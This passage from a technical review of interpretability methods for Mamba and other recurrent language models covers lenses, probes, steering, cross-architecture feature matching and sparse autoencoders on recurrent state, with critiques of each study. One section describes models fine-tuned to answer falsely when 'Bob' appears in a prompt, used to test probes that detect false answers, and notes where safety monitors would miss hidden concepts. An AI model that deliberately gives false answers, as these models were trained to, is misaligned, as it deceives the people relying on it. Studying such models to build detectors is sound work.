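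They first looked for a layer that restricts the flow of information in the 24-layer Mamba-130M. They used stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces of which only a few matter for any one input, and measured the entropy of the pieces' contributions in each layer. Layer 20 stood out with an entropy of 1.19, compared with 1.04 for layers 0–18 and 0.92 for layer 21. They interpreted this as a bottleneck, where varied information has to pass through a few parameters. But higher entropy normally means that contributions are spread over more pieces, so the measurement doesn't clearly support that interpretation.

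In layer 20, they selected the 668 of 768 "subspaces" whose values varied most across texts. Judging by their numbering, each subspace is a single coordinate of the layer's activations. They set each one to zero in turn and measured next-token accuracy. If accuracy fell by more than 2%, they multiplied that subspace by 5 (435 subspaces). If it changed by less than 2% in either direction, they multiplied it by 2 (155 subspaces). The intervention therefore changes more than three quarters of the layer. It needs no retraining, and they chose the settings using general text rather than the benchmarks.

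Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. Mamba-130M's accuracy at finding a fact planted in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. The benefit was smaller in the larger 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, whose average on RULER, a long-text benchmark, rose from 85.1% to 86.8%.

The controls are much less convincing. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the unsteered model scored 72.5%. Here are the scores when they steered different targets:

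| Target | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|
| No steering | 72.5% |
| Selected subspaces in layer 20 | 72.5% |
| Random subspaces in layer 20 | 67.0% |
| Layer 19 | 69.0% |
| Layer 21 | 59.0% |

Steering the selected subspaces hurt performance less than steering the other targets, but it did not improve on the unsteered model. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where IFEval shows the largest gain, 17.5%.

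Removing layer 20's activations also raised next-token accuracy, from 63.5% to 77.0%. Mohan and colleagues take this as further evidence of a bottleneck, arguing that the layer concentrates information too much. But the model improved both when they amplified these activations and when they deleted them, so it is unclear what the activations do. They also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long texts. It combines seven changes that they did not test separately, so its success doesn't show that the bottleneck was the problem. The benchmark gains may well be real, but the evidence that a bottleneck explains them is weak.

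### Reading predictions from the middle of a network

A model turns its final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary by normalising it and multiplying by a matrix $W_U$. In terms of the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U,$$

where the sum contains everything that the remaining layers add. The *logit lens* leaves out the sum:

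$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U .$$

This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$. It can be misleading if the middle layers represent information along different directions from the last layer. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer,

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

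which researchers train so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final one. ($A_\ell$ has nothing to do with the gates $A_t$.)

Both formulas require only a residual stream, so $F$ can be attention or a Mamba block. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3b. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers, though, the lenses mostly returned the current input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so a vector that has barely changed decodes to its original token.

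However, these lenses can't show what a layer holds in its recurrent state. To read the state, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers earlier in 2026. Wang and Reid computed how a small change in each number of the state affects the final residual stream, and averaged these derivatives over 1,000 texts to get a matrix $J$. For a state $s$, the lens is $\mathrm{LayerNorm}[J s]\, W_U$.

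They tested it on prompts with a known intermediate step. One prompt asks what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle is located, and the concept to find is "Seattle", which the prompt doesn't mention. On questions of this type, they scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked the intermediate concept in a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2:

| Lens | What it reads | Score |
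|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Residual stream | 0.379 |
| Tuned lens | Residual stream | 0.441 |
| Jacobian lens | Residual stream | 0.475 |
| Jacobian lens | Recurrent state | 0.557 |
| Jacobian lens | Both | 0.679 |

In the Space Needle prompt, the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and came back at the last token. A safety monitor that reads only the residual stream would have missed "Seattle" during that phrase. The state lens can also miss an answer. For a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never in the state's top 100.

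### Probes for answers that a model doesn't give

Paulo and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to a safety application. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven true-or-false tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions but want to know whether its answers to hard ones are false.

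Most of the probes recovered the correct answer although the model's output was wrong. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on "Alice" prompts | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all prompts | 0.54 | 0.54 |

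Contrast-consistent search is an unsupervised method, trained without labels for which answers are true. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It did little better than chance when the training data included "Bob" prompts, perhaps because negating a statement also reverses properties other than its truth. Another unsupervised method still reached 0.69 on Mamba under the same conditions.

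The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Logistic regression on Mamba scored 0.97 on sentiment but only 0.56 on subtraction. The model is able to subtract, since its own answers to hard "Alice" questions scored 0.91. Either it doesn't compute the correct difference when "Bob" is in the prompt, or it represents the result in a way that the probe can't read.

They also built a detector that combines the probes' outputs from all layers and flags unusual patterns. Depending on the probe, it separated "Bob" from "Alice" prompts with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

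### Probes of the recurrent state

All of these probes read the residual stream, while probes of the recurrent state have given mixed results. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained a small classifier on Mamba-130M's final state to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. A classifier trained on the average of the layer outputs did better, but its correlation with the right answers was only 0.25. Wagh and Singh attribute the first classifier's failure to the states for different sentences pointing in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999.

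The states may still contain information about the sentences. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but they differ in the sign of the second number. Wagh and Singh also averaged the 16 numbers in each channel's state before training the classifier, which throws away most of the state. The same procedure scored 79% on classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, which would be impossible if the states were all the same.

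Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They trained a second Mamba to rebuild a text from the first one's recurrent state and short convolution buffer. For Mamba-130M, the overlap with the original text was 98.6% at 4 tokens, 85.0% at 128 and 66.6% at 256. The rebuilt texts lost numbers most often. In 256-token news texts, 50.8% of numbers were missing for Mamba-130M and 22.7% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The rebuilt texts also lost more names of organisations and more of the tweets in African American English.

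Hossain and colleagues link these losses to how rarely such tokens appear in Mamba's training data. The decoder may also explain part of the pattern, because it started as a trained language model and can guess a missing "the" much more easily than a missing "42". A good reconstruction therefore makes the state seem to hold somewhat more information than it does.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

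A model may not use the information a probe finds, or may use it too late. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found a case of this in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a name, followed by a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to remember only one entry, but it often fails. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

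They trained probes at each layer to tell the right entry from the others. Without the extra word, the residual stream took nearly 10 layers to show clearly which entry mattered. The gates, which control what the layer writes to its state, took several layers more, so a probe can detect the relevant entry before the gates reflect it. Probes of the recurrent state, which has about a million numbers per layer in these models, also found less information about the right entry when the extra word was missing.

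Yarden and colleagues used activation patching to show that the gates were responsible. They took the gate values for the ten digits of the phone number from the run with the extra word and pasted them into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the run with the word, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy to the level of the run without the word. Multiplying these gates by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

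Without training a probe, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found where a model keeps early information, in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. They gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. Recall was best for facts at the beginning and end of the list. They multiplied each channel's gates together over the whole text to get the fraction of an early write that survives, and picked out the channels where most of the state kept at least 70%. Setting these channels' gates to zero during the first fact sharply reduced recall of that fact, while doing the same to the same number of random channels had little effect.

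Wang and Reid's interventions on the recurrent state gave less consistent results. In Mamba-2, they removed up to ten of the directions their lens had found in the state, at every token and across the middle half of the layers. The model still gave correct answers to all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use those directions, since the residual stream may carry the same information.

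Adding to the state had a clearer effect. In tests that replaced one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil, editing Mamba-2's state alone put the new concept among the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials. But the models often failed to reason with the new concept. For example, after a switch from Einstein to Newton in a question about a first name, they often answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". On such reasoning questions, editing Mamba-3's state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and the residual stream together gave it in none.

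## Whether different architectures learn the same features

Most of the tools in the previous section ran on Mamba with few changes. Researchers would save much more work if their findings carried over too. If a researcher has spent months identifying the features that a transformer uses to refuse harmful requests, and a state-space model learns the same features, the researcher already knows what to look for in it. Otherwise, they can reuse the tools but have to find the new model's features from scratch.

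The *universality hypothesis* is that different neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 while studying image networks. It can be true to different degrees. For example, two networks might learn the same features only if they share an architecture, or different architectures might learn the same common features but different rare ones.

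### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis by comparing the small transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. The two models use the same tokenizer, have residual streams of the same width (768 numbers) and learned from the same collection of text. The architecture is therefore a likely cause of any differences between their features, though the shared training data may be part of the reason for any similarities.

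Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, which gave 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, each with 24,576 atoms. They ran both models on the same one million tokens and recorded how active each atom was at each token. For every Pythia atom $i$, they then looked for the Mamba atom, in any layer, whose activations correlated best with it:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}}, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big),$$

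where each $v$ is a list of one million activations. The average of $\rho_i$ was 0.681, and more than a quarter of Pythia's atoms had a match above 0.95.

An average of 0.681 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a search over almost 590,000 Mamba atoms will find some fairly good matches by chance. Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, and the average stayed below about 0.2. Even two identical models would score below 1, because two training runs of an SAE can give different dictionaries.

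They therefore ran the search on two easier cases. With two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, the average was 0.806. With SAEs from two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, it was 0.725. About 0.19 of the shortfall from 1 therefore appears even when the model stays the same. Retraining Pythia adds another 0.08, and switching to Mamba adds only 0.04 more. The architecture's true effect may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers, which gives the search twice as many candidates that could match by chance.

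The pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the text, the SAEs or the size of the models:

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two SAEs on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Different web text | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| SAEs with twice as many atoms | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs with a fixed number of active atoms | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
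| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The first two columns never differ by more than 0.06. Matching features also tend to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matches one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

Single neurons matched much less well than SAE features. Mamba has no MLP neurons, so Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's neurons with the outputs of Mamba's SiLU functions. The average best correlation was 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. The weaker match between neurons fits the view that a feature is a direction spanning multiple neurons, which an SAE can isolate.

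The features of RWKV, the other recurrent model tested in *Towards Universality*, matched Pythia's less closely. The average score was 0.61 when matching Pythia's features to RWKV's, and 0.49 in the other direction. The paper's 2024 preprint suggests that the training of the SAEs might explain RWKV's lower scores, but does not confirm it.

### Simple features match best

Features with a correlation near 1 are mostly very simple, such as one active only on a particular word or punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the complexity of features from 1 to 4, and the more complex features had weaker matches. For example, Pythia and Mamba both have a feature for the phrase "more or less", with a correlation of 0.83. But a Pythia feature for certain kinds of intellectual works, such as treatises and hymns, had a correlation of only 0.355 with its best match in Mamba, a feature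 for long words related to books, videos and events.

Any network with a given tokenizer can be expected to have a feature for the token "in". The features that matter for safety, such as one for deceiving the user, would be more complex, and complex features match less well. However, they also match less well between two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture isn't necessarily the cause. Two features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation. To control for complexity, Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's score in the comparison of two Pythia models from its score in the comparison with Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 in either direction for more than 60% of features.

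This ambiguity also makes it hard to find features that only one architecture has. A low score could mean that Mamba lacks the feature, that Mamba has a version that responds differently, or that the Pythia feature is noise from SAE training. Features with scores below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues identified no features specific to one architecture, but they note that SAEs capture only some of a model's features, so rare features may still differ between architectures.

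### A claim that Mamba groups concepts differently

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, did look for features that only Mamba has. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each feature they recorded only whether it was active at a token, and they scored each pair by the Jaccard similarity,

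$$J = \frac{\text{tokens where both features are active}}{\text{tokens where at least one is active}} .$$

One paper reports that 99.98% of Mamba's 12,288 features are "aligned" with a Pythia feature, and concludes that the two architectures learn almost the same concepts. The evidence is much weaker than this number suggests. The paper counts a feature as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35, a threshold chosen after looking at the scores, and the highest score for any feature was 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that only about half of the tokens that activate one also activate the other.

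Nagaraj and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no random baseline. Unrelated features overlap more by chance when they are active more often. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens would score about 0.005 by chance, while two that are each active on half of tokens would score 0.33. No feature scored above 0.41, which is odd because Wang and colleagues found near-perfect matches for many single-token features. The low scores may be partly due to Nagaraj and colleagues treating the weakest activation the same as the strongest.

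The remaining 0.02% is three features, and the claim about grouping is based on one of them. This Mamba feature is active on times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a Spanish film title. Its closest match in Pythia is active only on the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size recurrent state forces it to put unrelated formatting details into one "junk drawer".

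A simpler explanation is that Nagaraj and colleagues used a smaller dictionary for Mamba, with 16 atoms per residual stream dimension compared with 64 for Pythia. When an SAE has fewer atoms, each one has to cover more, so the SAE could merge web addresses and timestamps even if Mamba represents them separately. The larger Pythia dictionary also gives every Mamba feature more candidates to match, which raises the alignment scores. Nagaraj and colleagues reply that the mixture looks too systematic to come from a small dictionary, since its parts all concern formatting, but they concede that this argument is only qualitative. Their SAEs also read the residual stream, so they didn't measure whether the recurrent state was short of space, which they present as a hypothesis. A first test would be to train dictionaries of the same relative size for both models.

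### Comparisons that don't use a dictionary

One can also compare models without an SAE by checking whether they represent the same texts as similar. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* for four transformers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba. They gave each model the same short texts, averaged its activations over the tokens of each text, and found each text's nearest neighbour. At the final layer, an average of 39% of texts had the same nearest neighbour in two transformers, and 23% had the same one in Mamba and a transformer, compared with 0.6% by chance. On a second set of texts, the figures were 47% and 31%.

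Mamba resembles the transformers less than they resemble each other, but far more than chance would predict. This gap in similarity almost disappears three quarters of the way through the networks and is largest at the final layer. Averaging over tokens may understate Mamba's similarity to the transformers, because its last-token representation separated different kinds of text better than the average did.

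Much of the disagreement may come from how the models scale and rotate the same information. Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps that translate one model's final activations into another's, then tested whether the translated vector for a new text was closest to the correct one of 32 vectors. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 97% across model pairs, and the best map was between Mamba and SmolLM2, a transformer.

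Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, compared a wider range of 43 models, including Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. Using 7,700 artificial sentences with controlled grammar, they measured how much each of 12 linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, affects the distances between sentences in a model's activations. This gives each model a profile across its layers. Release date best predicted which models had similar profiles, followed by model family, while architecture class added little.

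That result supports universality, but only for grammar in one kind of sentence. The effects of architecture and model family are also hard to separate when only a few families are not transformers. If RWKV-7's profile is unusual, the cause could as easily be something else about the RWKV family as recurrence.

### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Wang and colleagues trained separate dictionaries and matched them afterwards. A *crosscoder*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary for both models. It takes in the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of two models on the same text and computes one list of coefficients $f_i$. Each feature has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, so the crosscoder rebuilds the first model's activations as $\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i d_i^A$ and the second's as $\hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i d_i^B$. In the standard version, training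 minimises

$$\lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \big).$$

As in an ordinary SAE, the last term encourages the crosscoder to use few features at once. After training, a researcher compares the lengths of each feature's two directions. If the lengths are similar, the feature helps reconstruct both models' activations and counts as shared. If $d_i^B$ is close to zero, the feature belongs only to the first model.

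The standard crosscoder tends to find shared features and miss exclusive ones, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models reduces the error twice. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model. It fixes $d_i^B$ at zero in the part reserved for model A, so those features never have to be useful for model B. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the features that only one model had, but it also produced more false positives.

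Despite its title, the paper compares only transformers, not state-space models or hybrids. One pair is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which predates Qwen's hybrid models. The other is GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further. "Cross-architecture" here means transformers with different sizes, tokenizers and internal details.

The method found some real differences between those transformers. Qwen had a feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and reversing it produced a more truthful answer. In GPT-OSS, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature they had not been looking for, which controls refusals over copyright. But most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones did not appear in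 every training run. "Exclusive" also refers to the representation, so Llama can still discuss the Chinese Communist Party even though it has no single direction that does what Qwen's does.

They also checked whether the shared features work the same way in both models. They took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and built a vector for Qwen from those features' Qwen directions. Adding this vector made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the matched directions have similar effects. Repeating the experiment with Llama and a Mamba or hybrid model would directly test whether such features are shared across architectures.

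Crosscoders may need some work before they are reliable for models that differ this much. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two small networks from scratch, one with a single MLP per layer and one that sends each token to a few expert MLPs. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two networks were almost perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that it overstates what very different models have in common. Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right, because nothing makes separately trained networks use the same coordinates, and a feature that both have could easily point in unrelated directions. Chaudhari and colleagues then forced some of the shared features to have the same direction in both networks, which assumes that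 the coordinates do line up.

Wang and colleagues warn of the opposite error. If two models represent the same concept but respond most strongly to different examples of it, a crosscoder may produce two features, each exclusive to one model, instead of one shared feature.

### What a match leaves open

Two models can share a pattern that is useful in only one of them. Language models tend to represent numbers with components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports these periods in the vectors for number tokens in transformers, Mamba and the hybrid model Kimi-Linear. It also reports the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no network. This kind of agreement may therefore come entirely from the data.

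Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text. They trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on the transformer, 78 on the Gated DeltaNet and no better than chance on the LSTM, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

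A representation of numbers can have a strong period-10 pattern even when a probe can't read the last digit from it. Suppose a network represents the number $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, by the single value $Ar + Bm$. The strength of the period-10 pattern depends only on $A$. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, the number 37 becomes 7.003, and the last digit is easy to read. If $A$ and $B$ are both 1, variation in $m$ hides the digit: 37 and 28 both become 10, and no probe can tell them apart. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, the probe's accuracy rose above chance, which suggests that the residual stream matters more here than attention does.

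The correlations between Pythia and Mamba have a similar limit. They show that two features are active on the same tokens, but not how each model computes or uses them. For example, both models might have a feature for being inside a quotation, while only one uses it to decide when to close the quotation marks. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba and Pythia continue repeated sequences with the same basic algorithm but different components. The models may also respond differently to interventions. Mohan and colleagues found that small changes to internal activations affected the output about four times as strongly on average in Mamba-130M as in GPT-2, although Mamba's activations are also smaller.

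To find out whether matched features have the same function, a researcher would have to amplify or remove both and compare the effects. Wang and colleagues did not do this in their matching experiment. None of these comparisons covers Mamba's recurrent state, which can hold a concept that is missing from the residual stream, as in the Space Needle prompt.

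## Sparse autoencoders for the recurrent memory itself

An SAE on the residual stream can detect only what a recurrent layer retrieves from its memory at each token. To list the features in the memory itself, a researcher has to train an SAE on the recurrent state. The state and the update each token writes to it are both matrices, so the usual vector-shaped atoms fit them poorly.

### One write and one read

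The earlier formula for Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen's hybrid models, left out the gate $\alpha_t$ that fades the whole state. With this gate included, the update and the read are

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t .$$

The write is $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, where the write gate $\beta_t$ again sets the size of the correction. The product $v_t k_t^\top$ is an *outer product*, a matrix whose $j$-th column is $v_t$ multiplied by the $j$-th number of $k_t$. All its columns are multiples of $v_t$, so it has rank one.

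Suppose the state is

$$S_{t-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which holds the value (2, 4) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 6) under the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with key (1, 0) and value (6, 0), and both gates are 0.5. The layer first halves the state, so the key (1, 0) now returns (1, 2). This differs from the new value by (5, −2), and the layer adds half of the difference:

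$$S_t = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A query of (1, 0) then gives the output (3.5, 1). The second column has no effect on this output, so an SAE that reads the layer's output can't detect it. A later token with the query (0, 1) could still retrieve it.

### Atoms with the shape of a write

One could flatten the state matrix into a vector and train an ordinary SAE on it. Each head's state in Qwen3.5-0.8B is 128 by 128, so each atom would have 16,384 numbers. Such an atom can reconstruct part of a state, but it may mix up to 128 different writes, so it can't substitute for a single write.

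*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts each atom to an outer product $v_i w_i^\top$, where $w_i$ acts as the key and $v_i$ as the value, so an atom needs only 256 numbers. Young ran 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each through Qwen3.5-0.8B, saved the recurrent states from layers 1, 9 and 17, and trained a dictionary of 2,048 atoms for each head. The SAE keeps only the 32 largest coefficients for each state, instead of penalising the sum of all coefficients. An extra loss term revives atoms that have become inactive.

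With this restriction, the reconstruction error in layers 1 and 9 is within about 8% of that of an SAE with unrestricted atoms. In layer 17, where the states are less dominated by a single direction, the error is 1.75 times the unrestricted SAE's.

Most of the experiments use head 4 of layer 9. Only 316 of its 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text. One responds to punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another to the later pieces of a name that the text has just introduced. Young sorted the 316 atoms by how closely they match the model's writes at the tokens where they are active. For 222 atoms, which Young calls registers, the average cosine similarity was 0.26. For the other 94, called bundles, it was close to zero. Random matrices of this size have a similarity of about 0.001, so the registers match the writes well above chance but are far from copies of them.

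### Replacing a write

Young's main test checks whether an atom can do the job of a write:

1. Choose a token and find the atom with the largest coefficient there.
2. Subtract the model's own write, $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, from the state.
3. Add the atom, multiplied by its coefficient.
4. Let the model continue, and measure how far its predictions for the next token have moved from the original ones.

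The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions haven't changed. Young compared the atom with deleting the write and with inserting a random atom at the same coefficient. The table gives the median divergence for head 4:

| Layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
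| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom disturbed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The heads of layer 9 averaged 89.3%, so head 4's result was not unusual. In one head of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, with atoms adapted to that model, the rate was 88.1% over 2,500 positions.

However, an atom can beat deletion and still be a poor substitute for the original write. In the two-by-two example, deleting the write changes the answer to the query (1, 0) from (3.5, 1) to (0.5, 1). If a researcher instead inserts an atom with $v_i = (0.8, 0.6)$, $w_i = (1, 0)$ and a coefficient of 2, the answer becomes (2.1, 2.2). This is closer to the original than deletion's answer, but its second number is more than twice what it should be. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.26 would still count as a win, but it does far worse than this one. Even with the best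 possible coefficient, the remaining error in the state is 97% as large as after deletion.

The atoms are also imperfect substitutes. In a follow-up on 87 atoms, inserting the atom still changed the model's most likely next token at about 40% of positions, compared with 63–70% for deletion.

Part of the atoms' success could come from what all writes have in common. Jiang and colleagues found that the keys and values in three larger hybrid models lie mostly along a few directions that hardly depend on the text. One direction typically accounted for 39–74% of their squared length on books and 72–90% on random tokens. If the same holds in Qwen3.5-0.8B, replacing a write with an atom could work better than deleting it because the atom resembles a typical write, even if it captures nothing specific to the current token. A random atom is a weak control for this because it may point away from the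 common directions. Young checked three example atoms against the main principal component of the writes, which matched the model's writes poorly. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so the average write remains untested. A fairer control would replace each write with the head's average write or with a write from an unrelated token.

Common directions can't explain everything, though, because bundles did almost as well as registers (89.0% against 91.4%). Even atoms whose typical similarity to the write was negative beat deletion 91.5% of the time. Adding such an atom usually takes the state further from the original than deletion does, so it is unclear why the predictions improve.

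When Young deleted the writes wherever a register was active, across 20 texts, the model's loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. This is hard to reconcile with the table. If deleting one write in this head typically moves the predictions by about 1 nat (1.4 bits), deleting many should raise the loss much more.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Young also derived a formula for how an edit to the state changes a token's score. Suppose a researcher adds $\varepsilon v_i w_i^\top$ to the state. At each later step the gate shrinks the edit, and the delta rule erases the part of it that lies along the new key. If the later keys are nearly perpendicular to $w_i$, the erasing has almost no effect, and only the product of the gates matters. A later query $q_t$ then retrieves $v_i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot q_t$. If the later layers pass the result through unchanged, the token's score changes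 by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, G \, (w_i \cdot q_t)\,(v_i \cdot u),$$

where $G$ is the product of the gates and $u$ is the token's output embedding, translated into the head's coordinates. With two gates of 0.9 and 0.8, $w_i \cdot q_t = 0.5$ and $v_i \cdot u = 2$, an edit of size 1 raises the score by 0.72. (Young's paper is inconsistent about which side of the matrix holds the key. The formula requires it to be on the right.)

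In head 4 of layer 9, the formula fitted the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit) for the tokens that the edit affects most. $R^2$ was about 0.05 for the token ranked fiftieth.

Even the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. Young writes in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters. But according to the appendix, $G$ also has to account for the effects of later layers, and Young estimated it by least squares, with one fitted number for each combination of prompt, atom and token. With so many fitted numbers, a good fit may show little more than that larger edits have proportionally larger effects.

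A separate test of 2,000 edits better shows how well the formula predicts. For each target token, Young computed the direction that should raise its score and wrote it into the state at one position. The score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time. But the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.16, and $R^2$ was −0.06, slightly worse than always guessing the average. So the formula is useful for choosing the direction of an edit, but not its strength.

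### Changing what the model writes

To steer generated text, Young wrote the chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens, and the edit counted as a success if the target token appeared at least once. For targets that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 100%. For the other three groups of targets, which did not fit the context, the rate stayed at 0%.

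The 100% comes from 300 trials, but the experiment used only eight target tokens, and these trials appear to cover two of them, each in 30 prompts and at five positions. The edit worked less often at six times the size of the model's write than at three times. The test did not measure the quality of the rest of the text. Young calls this the first steering of its kind in a recurrent layer, although Paulo and colleagues had steered Mamba and RWKV through the whole state two years earlier.

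More importantly, the direction comes from the target token's output embedding, not from the SAE's dictionary, so the experiment would have worked equally well if the SAE had learned nothing. It does show that one head's memory can influence the output.

Two other experiments do use learned atoms. In the smaller one, Young picked an atom and found the token whose probability fell most when the atom's writes were missing. Deleting these writes at 150 positions lowered the token's log probability by a median of 0.116 nats. This made no practical difference because the token was already ranked about 68,000th. Adding the atom at other positions had no significant effect.

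The other experiment is more encouraging. In layer 9 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, Young amplified the atoms that were most active at the ends of sentences. Line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random atoms at twice that strength raised them to 19.0. Young chose the strength after seeing the results, but the effect remained significant after a correction for this. A similar attempt in layer 12 to change how often the model used capitalised words failed. No atom there clearly separated proper nouns from other words.

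### Reconstructing a state and replacing a write

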